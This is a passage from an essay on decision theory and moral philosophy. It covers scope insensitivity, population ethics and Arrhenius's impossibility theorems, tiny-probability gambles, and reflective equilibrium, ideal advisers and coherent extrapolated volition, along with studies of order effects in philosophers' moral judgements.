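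The linear rule is simpler because it has no adjustable parameter. That is a good reason to use it for 100 lives, where the choice of rule makes almost no difference, but a weak reason to bet 10,000 lives on a 1% chance. The linear rule also favours gambles with a very small chance of an enormous payoff, and adding some caution about risk may not prevent this. With r(p) = p², Buchak's rule values a 1% chance of saving a billion people at 100,000 lives, ten times the 10,000 saved by the certain option.

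The analyst can at least look for the smallest decision on which the rules clearly disagree. For example, the analyst could ask how many people an option would have to save, on the toss of a coin, to be as good as saving 5,000 people for certain. The answer is 10,000 under the linear rule and about 15,500 under the capped rule. If the certain option saved 10,000 people, no number would be enough under the capped rule. These questions are far easier to think about than questions about a billion lives, and even quite rough answers would distinguish the rules. But they are still hypothetical questions about large numbers, and people often give strange answers to those.

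### Insensitivity to quantity

The best-known example is a 1993 study by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked people how much their household would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

The value per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. On a curve fitted to the payments for the smallest and largest numbers of birds, doubling the number of birds raises the payment by about 1.4%, which gives about $102 for 200 million birds. An analyst who had asked only about 2,000 birds and scaled up the answer in proportion would get $8 million.

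If these averages described one person, the amount that person paid would also depend on how the birds were divided among programmes. The person would pay $80 for each of a hundred programmes that saved 2,000 birds, or $8,000 in all, but only $88 for a single programme that saved all 200,000. Limited budgets would stop anyone from really paying $80 a hundred times, but they can't explain why the group that read about 200,000 birds offered hardly any more than the others, unless $80 was already close to the most its members could afford.

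Psychologists mostly treat the pattern as an error. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, decide how much the image upsets them, and turn that feeling into dollars. The number of birds doesn't change the picture. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich found support for this kind of account in 2004 by asking people to donate to save either one panda or four. People gave more for four pandas than for one when dots represented the animals, but about the same when the researchers used appealing pictures.

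Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had proposed in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. This is harder to classify as an error, because someone who wants to do their bit for birds may feel that $80 is the right amount whatever the programme achieves, and their answer then accurately reports what they want. But it doesn't measure how much they value birds, so an analyst shouldn't use it that way.

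The economist Richard Carson and others criticised the bird study. Desvousges and colleagues had recruited people in shopping malls, and the questionnaire also described the number of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the whole population. A person who cares about the survival of bird populations could reasonably see little difference between these. On this interpretation, the answers reflect a real attitude, and the analyst was wrong to assume that people value birds one at a time.

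The same explanation is less comfortable when the quantity is human lives. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people rated a programme that would save 4,500 lives as more beneficial in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000. Survival matters just as much to a refugee in the larger camp, and most people would probably agree if they saw the two cases together. Their agreement would be some evidence that their original ratings were mistaken.

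Later tests have been more favorable to the surveys. In 1993 a panel of experts under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the American government to require evidence that people's answers to such surveys respond to quantity. Carson's 1997 review found that in most studies people did offer to pay more for larger quantities. In 2012 Desvousges and two other colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and were less impressed. Roughly a third of the studies passed every test of sensitivity to quantity, about one in seven failed, and the rest had mixed results.

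Passing such a test requires only that people pay detectably more for a larger amount. If they paid $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000, a large enough survey would pass. A stricter test is whether the amounts add up. What someone would pay for one improvement, plus what they would pay for a second once they had the first, should roughly equal what they would pay for both at once. In a 2015 study of river and lake quality, Desvousges and colleagues found that the separate payments came to about three times the payment for the whole, even though the original version of the survey had passed the ordinary test.

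People usually respond more to quantity when they see several quantities side by side. This may be because 2,000 birds means little without something to compare it with. But people shown two numbers may also feel obliged to give a higher answer for the larger one, much as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit absurd rules. The comparison is better evidence than a single answer, especially about which programme the person prefers. It is much weaker evidence about how many times better one programme is than another, which an extrapolation to billions of lives depends on.

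If an analyst fits a rule to the payments as they stand, the rule will level off very early, perhaps after the first few thousand lives. An analyst who treats the pattern as an error will have to get the value of large numbers from another source, most likely a principle the person accepts. For example, the person may believe that saving someone's life is equally important however many others are also saved. That belief supports the linear rule even if the person's payments level off, and under expected utility it commits them to taking the 1% chance of saving a billion people.

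## Extending moral principles to extreme cases

Many people who accept the principle that every life saved matters equally will still think it wrong to choose a 1% chance of saving a billion lives over saving 10,000 for certain. They can reject the principle, distrust their reaction, or decide that the principle doesn't apply to such cases. Which response is reasonable depends partly on how much error their moral judgements contain.

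### Moral theories as fitted curves

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) compares moral theorising to fitting a curve to measurements that contain error. The measurements are people's moral judgements and the curves are moral theories. A curve that passes through every point overfits, because it reproduces the errors too. Underfitting is the opposite mistake of choosing the simplest curve regardless of the measurements.

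A person overfits a moral principle by adding an exception for every case where its verdict feels wrong. "Save the larger group, unless it is far away" may fit the person's reactions better than "save the larger group", but the exception may only reproduce a tendency to ignore distant people. They underfit by keeping the shorter principle despite good reasons for an exception.

Beckstead uses Bayes' rule to weigh a moral theory's fit with people's judgements against other considerations. The theory's probability depends on how well it predicts those judgements, allowing for error, and on its prior probability, which is how plausible it was before anyone considered them. The prior reflects background knowledge, hunches and any preference for simple theories. The more error someone expects in the judgements, the more they should rely on the prior.

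Suppose a person gives a simple theory a probability of 80% and its only rival 20%. They then consider some cases where their judgement agrees with the rival:

| Judgements against the simple theory | Chance that each is right | New probability of the simple theory |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 31% |
| One | 60% | 73% |
| Ten, with independent errors | 60% | 6% |
| Ten, all sharing the same error | 60% | 73% |

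The last two rows differ because repetition removes only independent errors. In Beckstead's example, taking many compass readings helps someone find north if the needle wobbles at random around north, but not if it wobbles around some other direction. Similarly, philosophers can invent dozens of cases in which no number of headaches seems as bad as one death, but if people misjudge all of these cases for the same reason, together they provide little more evidence than one case would.

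He argues that moral errors are common and often share a cause. People in the past were confident that slavery was acceptable. In experiments, people will pay almost nothing more to spare ten times as many people a kidney stone. Philosophers have found sets of judgements that nearly everyone accepts but that contradict one another, so at least one judgement in each set must be wrong.

Beckstead concludes that a few counterexamples are weak evidence against a theory that otherwise does well, so he gives less weight to intuitions about particular cases. But he thinks intuitions about general principles are also less reliable than people believe, so his argument doesn't justify trusting a principle just because it sounds obvious.

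The source of the prior also matters. Scientists can check whether simple curves predict new measurements, but nobody can check a moral theory that way. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity is a virtue in moral theories. If someone cares about several things for their own sake, the simplest theory may underfit their values badly.

An analyst who wants to summarise one person's preferences also needs a different standard of error from Beckstead, who treats judgements as evidence about moral truth. Beckstead accepts that judgements may contain less error if morality is only about what people would prefer under ideal conditions. They would still contain some error, since a person who believes that every patient's pain matters is not acting on that belief if they offer the same sum however many patients it would help.

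### Standards that agree on ordinary cases

A theory can also fail in extreme cases without any error in the judgements it is based on. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, applies this to concepts such as happiness, which combines positive emotions, satisfaction with life and a sense of meaning. These usually go together, so people who weight them differently will agree about how happy most of the lives they encounter are. They may disagree completely about someone who is permanently euphoric on a drug and does nothing else. Alexander thinks moral standards also agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones.

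Extreme cases are a particular problem for a decision procedure, because applying such a procedure often means looking for the option with the highest score. Suppose an analyst chooses among ten thousand possible societies by measuring happiness as positive emotion alone. The highest-scoring society will probably have an unusually high level of positive emotion compared with its level of meaning. So even if the measure works well for a society picked at random, it works less well for this one.

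Asking more questions about ordinary cases won't solve this if the competing standards give the same answers to all of them. Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has an example of exact agreement.

### Total, average and critical-level views

Philosophers who compare populations often represent how well each person's life goes with a number, called welfare. A life with a welfare of 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. These numbers have to be comparable between people, unlike the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. There are three simple ways to combine them:

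- The total view adds up everyone's welfare.
- The average view divides the total by the number of people.
- A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare and adds up the results.

If n people have a total welfare of T and the critical level is c, the population's value is T on the total view, T/n on the average view and T − cn on the critical-level view. When two populations are the same size, the one with the higher total also has the higher average and the higher critical-level value. All three views therefore rank populations of a fixed size in the same way, so a person's choices between such populations cannot show which view they hold.

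Now compare 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 100 with 2 trillion people who each have a welfare of 1:

| View | 10 billion at 100 | 2 trillion at 1 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | Second |
| Average | 100 | 1 | First |
| Critical level of 2 | 980 billion | −2 trillion | First |

With a critical level of 2, the second population is worse than no people at all, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. Raising the critical level from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the second population from slightly better than the first to slightly worse.

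Unlike the linear and capped rules for saving lives, these views can disagree about a single person. Adding someone with a welfare of 50 to the first population raises its total by 50 and its critical-level value by 48, but slightly lowers its average. An analyst could therefore test the average view by asking whether adding one person with a good life would be bad. To distinguish the total view from a critical level of 2, the analyst would have to ask about adding someone with a welfare between 0 and 2, and many people probably have no settled opinion about that.

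Under the total view, for any population of very happy people, there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living, because its total wellbeing is higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to this implication in 1984 and called it the Repugnant Conclusion.

The other two views avoid it in this example but have implications that may be worse. Parfit imagined a hell in which everyone suffers terribly, and a second hell that contains the same people and many others who suffer slightly less. If the first hell has a million people with a welfare of −100 and the second adds ten million with −90, the average rises from −100 to about −91. The second hell is therefore better on the average view, although it only adds ten million people who suffer.

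On the critical-level view in the table, adding 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 reduces the value of the world by 2 trillion. Adding 10 billion people with a welfare of −100 reduces it by only 1.02 trillion. So it would be better to add 10 billion people in torment than 2 trillion people whose lives are worth living.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

A more complicated formula can't avoid every implication of this kind. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox compares three populations. A has 10 billion people at a welfare of 100. A+ has the same people and a separate group of 10 billion at 50. B has 20 billion people, all at 80. Many people make the following judgements:

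1. A+ is not worse than A, because the additional people have good lives and nobody else is affected.
2. B is better than A+, because it has more welfare in total and no inequality.
3. A is better than B, because people's lives are better in A and there are already plenty of them.

If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement.

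The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved stronger results, some of which Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out informally. The simplest one has four conditions:

- Quality: at least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
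- Egalitarian dominance: if two equal populations are the same size and everyone is better off in the first, the first is better.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.

Suppose that 10 billion people at welfare level 100 are a population of the kind the quality condition requires. Now suppose that they all rise to 101 and that 1.99 trillion people are added at 1. Dominance addition implies that the result is not worse. Inequality aversion implies that it would be at least as good for all 2 trillion people to be at 2. (If this step needs more than 1.99 trillion additional people, some larger number is enough.) Egalitarian dominance implies that it would be better still for them all to be at 3. So 2 trillion people at 3 are better than 10 billion at 100, which contradicts the quality condition if 3 counts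 as very low welfare.

The total view violates the quality condition. The average view and the critical-level view in the table both violate dominance addition, because adding so many people at 1 makes the population worse. Arrhenius had earlier proved that any complete and transitive ranking of populations must have at least one of six unwelcome implications, including the Repugnant Conclusion and the implication that a population can be better than one of the same size in which everyone is happier.

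Anyone who accepts all of the conditions is mistaken about at least one of them, however carefully they have considered each, but the theorems don't identify which one is false. Beckstead adds that a few philosophers found these conflicts with relatively little effort, so there are probably many more. He calls the search for a theory of population ethics "damage control", because every theory will conflict with some judgements that people are confident about.

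One alternative is to give up completeness and leave some pairs of populations unranked. Eckersley recommends this for AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives, and proves that leaving one comparison open is never enough. Suppose a person in Parfit's example leaves open only the comparison between A and B. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A by transitivity, so the comparison isn't open. The person must leave at least two comparisons open. They also need a way to act when options are unranked. Eckersley suggests looking for a different option, asking someone else to decide or choosing at random, but admits that none of these is ideal.

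### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Many of these conflicts arise from a series of steps that each look reasonable. In one of Temkin's examples, two people receive painful but non-fatal electric shocks for nine years. Each new case has twice as many people, and the shocks last 10% less time. Each case seems worse than the one before. In the 200th, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ people receive shocks for roughly a fifth of a second, and many people think this is less bad than the first case.

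In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) construct a series of this kind using probabilities. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then offers to exchange that for a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade also multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

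| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 7,000 | 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ | 0.09% |

Every trade looks good, since the person gets ten times as much for a slightly higher risk of death. But after 7,000 trades they will almost certainly die that night, when they could have had another year. In the original example the devil makes 50,000 trades, which leaves the person less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

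The person must accept the whole sequence, refuse at least one trade, or deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better than the start. Beckstead and Thomas call the first two options recklessness and timidity, and the third gives up transitivity. One advantage of their example over Temkin's is that probability has no natural boundary between high and low. Someone might say that a brief shock is a different kind of harm from nine years of shocks, but chances of 50% and 49.95% don't differ in kind.

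### The costs of accepting or refusing the trades

Someone who maximises the expected number of happy years will accept every trade, because each one multiplies that number by 9.99. More generally, a reckless person will give up any certain payoff for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness causes problems with gambles that have no largest prize. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

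A reckless person will consider a gamble like this better than any prize it could pay. Suppose they have two separate tickets of equal value and play the first. Whatever they win, they would rather have the second ticket, so they know in advance that the first will disappoint them.

Recklessness also makes any chance of an infinite payoff better than any finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine future people who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These people could use their resources to build an excellent society for everyone. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value instead, and keep doing so as success comes to seem even less likely.

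A timid person avoids this by refusing some trade, usually because the value of a payoff is capped. If the payoffs were lives saved instead of years, starting from one life, the earlier capped rule would accept five trades and refuse the sixth, giving up a chance to save a million people to keep a 0.1% better chance of saving 100,000.

Refusing a trade like this conflicts with other strong judgements. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid person thinks a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large, would be no better. An engineer offers to improve the machine. It will still work 10% of the time, but in one in a hundred of those cases it will save 999 people, and in the rest it will save 10,000. This is surely an improvement. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes in all, the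 machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person thinks this is no better than the original machine, so they must object to at least one of the changes or give up transitivity.

A limit on value can also make distant events matter in strange ways. If the limit applies to all the good lives ever lived, the importance of helping people in extreme poverty depends on how many people lived well in remote galaxies long ago. If enough of them did, total value is already close to the limit, and helping hundreds of millions of people adds almost nothing.

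Another timid approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because any outcome can be divided into many more specific outcomes that are each very unlikely. A better version ignores only payoffs so extreme that the chance of a result at least that good, or at least that bad, is below a fixed threshold. But with a threshold of 0.1%, someone who otherwise maximises expected years will accept 6,904 of the devil's trades and refuse the next. They avoid the last 96 trades in the table but still exchange a certain year of life for about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a much longer one.

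Giving up transitivity lets the person keep all their judgements about the trades. Each ticket is better than the one before, and the first is better than the last. But if the devil offers all 7,001 tickets at once, none of them is the best choice, as with the boxes of Christmas ornaments. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response, though they think it is reasonable to take it more seriously after seeing the problems with the other two.

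### Revising the intuition or the principle

The philosopher Michael Huemer defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008. He argued that it follows from principles, similar to those in Arrhenius's theorem, that are harder to reject than the intuition against it. He also gave two reasons to distrust the intuition: people can't imagine the difference between billions and trillions, and they may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one.

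Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, made a similar argument about pain. He held that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in their eye. Anyone who disagrees has to explain where a series of small steps like Temkin's goes wrong. But Yudkowsky didn't accept every conclusion of this kind. If a stranger claimed magical powers and threatened to kill a vast number of people unless he got five dollars, Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay.

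Explaining an intuition as a bias is most convincing when the bias clearly pushes in one direction. Insensitivity to quantity would make 2 trillion lives seem less valuable than they are, which supports Huemer. The direction of the bias is less clear in the devil's trades. People have trouble imagining 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ years, so they may undervalue the payoff. But they also respond too little to differences between small probabilities, and will pay about as much to insure against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in 10 million. This could lead them to overvalue the 0.09% chance, and nobody knows how to correct for both biases at once.

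Those who count the verdict against the principle can point out that some counterexamples do refute a theory. Beckstead thinks a counterexample is especially strong if the theory's supporters didn't intend the implication, the case is unlike those they had in mind, and the judgement against the implication is close to one that people hold firmly in ordinary life. Parfit's two hells example has all three features, because people who like the average view are usually thinking about the quality of good lives, and almost everyone agrees that adding people who suffer makes things worse.

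The Repugnant Conclusion is weaker evidence by this test. It is unlike the cases that make the total view attractive, but people have no firm everyday opinions about trillions of lives that are barely worth living. Beckstead says he doesn't find the judgement that A is better than B very compelling. Anyone who rejects the total view because of that judgement still needs a replacement. By Arrhenius's theorem, any complete and transitive replacement that satisfies the quality condition will violate one of the other three conditions.

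In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists, including Beckstead and Broome, published a joint statement on the question. They agreed that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. This doesn't commit them to the conclusion or to the total view. Their position is sensible given the theorems, since someone who rejects every theory with a terrible implication may have no theory left. But people still have to decide how much the implication counts against a theory.

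Beckstead's own practical advice is to use different principles for different problems, even if the principles are inconsistent with each other. He compares moral theories to computer programs, which are most likely to fail when they are run on extreme inputs, used for a new purpose, or patched by someone who didn't understand the original fault. Decisions about infinite value have all three problems. Physicists used Niels Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom for more than a decade because it predicted more than the alternatives, and they knew where not to rely on it. They learned its limits from experiments, but an analyst who restricts the total view to populations of some maximum size has only the person's discomfort with its implications to set the limit.

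## Asking what people would prefer after reflection

Someone who refuses a 1% chance of saving a billion people may not grasp how large a billion is, or may care about something that "every life matters equally" leaves out. We can't tell which explanation is right by fitting a rule to their present choices. Several philosophers have proposed asking instead what the person would prefer if they knew more, had more time and thought more clearly.

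The proposal is most attractive where the person has made a simple mistake. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his stated preference without getting him the diamond. Most conflicts in a record of preferences are harder, because no single fact would settle them. The main proposals differ in how much about the person would be changed before asking what they prefer.

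### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls set out an early version in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) and developed it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with their considered judgements, the ones they make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and then check what the revision implies elsewhere. They reach reflective equilibrium when nothing more needs to change.

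The person who refuses the gamble on a billion lives could decide to accept it. Or they could qualify the principle so that every life still matters equally, but nobody should stake thousands of lives on a tiny chance. They would then have to test the new principle on other cases, such as the devil's offers of longer life at slightly worse odds, where following it might mean refusing a trade that looks good.

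An advantage of this method is that the person makes every revision and can object to any of them. But Rawls gave no formula for weighing a simple principle against a judgement about a case, so two people who start with the same judgements may reach different results. An error can also survive the process if it affects many judgements in the same way, because the wrong judgements would agree with each other and with a principle. The compass needle in Beckstead's example has this kind of error, since it always points in the same wrong direction.

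### Ideal advisers

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A fear of all dogs that began with a single bite might not survive.

In 1986, Peter Railton added a step by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. This step matters because an adviser who knows everything has different needs from the person being advised. Such an adviser would have no use for a map, but would want someone who is lost to look for one.

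David Velleman objected in 1988 that there is more than one vivid way to represent the same facts. A table of deaths, a photograph and a story could each leave the person with a different desire, and the instruction to be vivid doesn't determine which to use. In the panda study, for example, the appealing pictures were surely more vivid than the dots, but they made donors less sensitive to the number of animals.

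David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one adviser could appreciate all the lives a person might lead. Sobel considered an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives her society offers. Her experience depends partly on not knowing, so an adviser who remembers several other lives can't have it. The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but might still be unable to compare the lives fairly. Rosati pointed out that people also need a particular character to appreciate a particular life. A shy person and a gregarious one experience the same party quite differently, and nobody can be both at once. If the adviser changes character for each life, it is unclear why the actual person should care what the adviser wants.

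These objections matter little when a choice depends on a few facts, as Lonnie's does. They are much more serious for the choice between 10 billion excellent lives and 2 trillion lives barely worth living, because nobody could vividly appreciate even a small sample of either population.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted a goal for a very powerful AI system that wouldn't impose its programmers' moral principles on everyone else. He proposed that the system predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further in one another's company. It would start from detailed models of people's minds and act on the wishes they would share. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

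Yudkowsky's method of extrapolating people's volition changes their characters as well as their information. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. He also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky would leave the decision to kill Steve out of Fred's extrapolated volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it.

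Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how far a prediction can be trusted:

- Spread is the extent to which the person's future wishes are unpredictable.
- Muddle is the extent to which they contradict each other. Someone who will reject a banana if they get one and complain if they don't is muddled about bananas.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

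He thought that spread, muddle and distance should weaken a recommendation to do something much more than a warning against it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, though it may be a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

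Yudkowsky described these quantities as ad hoc and expected to revise the proposal. He meant it only as a starting procedure, which could replace itself if people would want a different one. He was much more cautious about what one human should do for another. He thought a friend helping Fred shouldn't go beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that. An analyst summarising someone's preferences is in the friend's position, and has no model of anyone's brain.

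### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong, who proposed weighting preferences by higher-order preferences, would change the person as little as possible. In his one-step hypotheticals, someone gives their first judgement of a problem that is new to them, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He calls this a first tentative step towards extrapolated volition, because the person encounters something new but doesn't become smarter or better.

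In Armstrong's notation, a judgement assigns a number J(s, t) to a pair of situations. The sign shows which situation the person prefers and the size shows how strongly. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so J(t, s) = −J(s, t), and J is undefined for any pair the person wouldn't compare. An AI system would estimate the judgements a person would make in response to a huge number of short prompts, assuming each was the first they had received in, say, a week. Since nobody receives all these prompts, the answer to one can't influence the answer to another.

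An analyst who puts a hundred new questions to a real person doesn't have this advantage, because the person may try to make later answers fit earlier ones. When a reader asked whether the hypotheticals would reveal preferences or force people to invent them, Armstrong said they would do a bit of both. He also expected the answers to depend on wording and contradict each other more than answers to ordinary questions do. One-step hypotheticals therefore add answers about unfamiliar situations to the record of a person's preferences, but someone still has to resolve the conflicts in that record.

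| Method | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | Considered judgements and possible principles | Whichever judgement or principle the person is less sure of | A set of principles and judgements that agree |
| Ideal adviser | The person's desires and all the relevant facts | Knowledge and errors in reasoning | What the informed version would want for the actual person |
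| Coherent extrapolated volition | Detailed models of people's minds | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and social development | Wishes that people would share |
| One-step hypotheticals | The person as they are and an unfamiliar question | Only that the person considers the question | First judgements, some of them contradictory |

### The order of arguments

Someone who reflects for long enough may hear every relevant argument, but they have to hear them in some order. Suppose Ana gives the total view of populations and a critical-level view a probability of 50% each. One argument for the total view is that adding people with lives worth living is good for the people added and harms nobody. One argument against it is that a vast population with lives barely worth living can't be better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

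Suppose Ana starts with a probability of 50% for the total view, and the argument in favour multiplies its odds by 4 while the argument against divides them by 4. If she hears the argument in favour first, her probability rises to 80% and then returns to 50%. In the other order, it falls to 20% and then returns to 50%. The order makes no difference to her final probability as long as each argument has a fixed weight.

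But people often interpret a new argument in the light of what they already believe. If Ana already favours the total view, she may put her reaction to the vast population down to a failure to imagine large numbers, as Huemer does. If she already favours a critical level, she may answer the argument for adding people by saying that a life barely worth living isn't good enough to improve the world. Suppose that an argument against the view she favours therefore changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5:

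| What Ana hears first | Total view after one argument | Total view after both |
|---|---|---|
| The argument for it | 80% | 73% |
| The argument against it | 20% | 27% |

In either case, Ana now knows both arguments and has a reply to the one she rejects, so hearing them again gives her no reason to change her mind. If an analyst asks what she would believe after considering both arguments, there are therefore two stable answers.

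She could try to correct for this by imagining she had heard the arguments in the other order. That might bring her back to 50%, which is a reasonable result but doesn't tell her which view to use. With twenty arguments there are more than two billion billion possible orders, and she would need some way to combine the views they lead to.

### Order effects among philosophers

If reflection cures order effects, professional philosophers should be less vulnerable to them, because they have spent years reflecting on moral cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and in two comparison groups. In 2015 they repeated the test under conditions that should have helped the philosophers, and reported the results in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They tested 497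 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had philosophy doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

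Switch had an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The order therefore also affected how many people saw no moral difference between the two acts:

| Share who rated both acts the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
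| All participants who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The shift looks larger among ethicists than among other philosophers, but this comparison included only 99 ethicists, and the difference could be due to chance. There was no sign that expertise made the effect smaller. Philosophers who already knew the problem, or who said they'd had a stable opinion about it before the experiment, were no less affected.

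Philosophers did no better on disasters like the disease that threatens 600 people. When the researchers described the options in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the risky one, compared with 32% when they described them in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. Answers were closer to an even split on the second disaster that each participant judged. This counts against the explanation that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", since that reading should have given the wording the same effect on both disasters.

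Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and read instructions to consider both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent about twice as long on their answers as the other participants. Reflection changed what they thought, since only 39% of them rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases and the wording of the disasters affected them as much as the others. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a modest reduction in these effects.

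A wish to be consistent may even have caused part of the order effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel obliged to condemn diverting the boxcar too, but someone who has just approved of diverting it still finds the push hard to accept. If so, people were adjusting their weaker judgement to fit a stronger one, much as Rawls recommends, but only when the case they felt more strongly about came first.

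The evidence on general principles is mixed. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. That effect didn't recur in the second study, where the figures were 59% and 62%, but only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a good test. There was a different effect on another principle. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less directly, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

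Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' moral judgements depended on whether they or someone else was the person acting in the story. The effect was about as large as in other people but went in a different direction. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists and lay people for five biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than the lay people in a few cases.

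A minute or two alone with a questionnaire is a poor substitute for the long process that Rawls described, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that the order of the cases doesn't sway some experts. They doubt that it would change the mind of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem. But an analyst can't assume that telling someone to think carefully will produce a settled preference. It would be safer to present the arguments to the person in both orders, some weeks apart, and rely on the answers that stay the same.

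### Changes that look good one at a time

Reflection could also go wrong without any order effect. Armstrong imagined a series of future versions of himself, later known as "Mahatma Armstrong", in which each version chooses the values of the next:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to favour humans, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
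4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too vague a boundary and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds life just as vague, because of cases like viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that there may be beauty in anything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that living things destroy each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in permanent stasis.

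Each version approves of the next change, but Armstrong 1 would be appalled by the result. Similarly, the coffee drinker who can't taste one more grain of sugar can end up with an unacceptable cup through a series of acceptable steps. Armstrong claims only that his values could drift like this. He gives Armstrong 7's values no credit for having developed from his own, because torture could also make him accept almost any values. If his extrapolated values conflict badly with his present ones, he wants the present ones to prevail.

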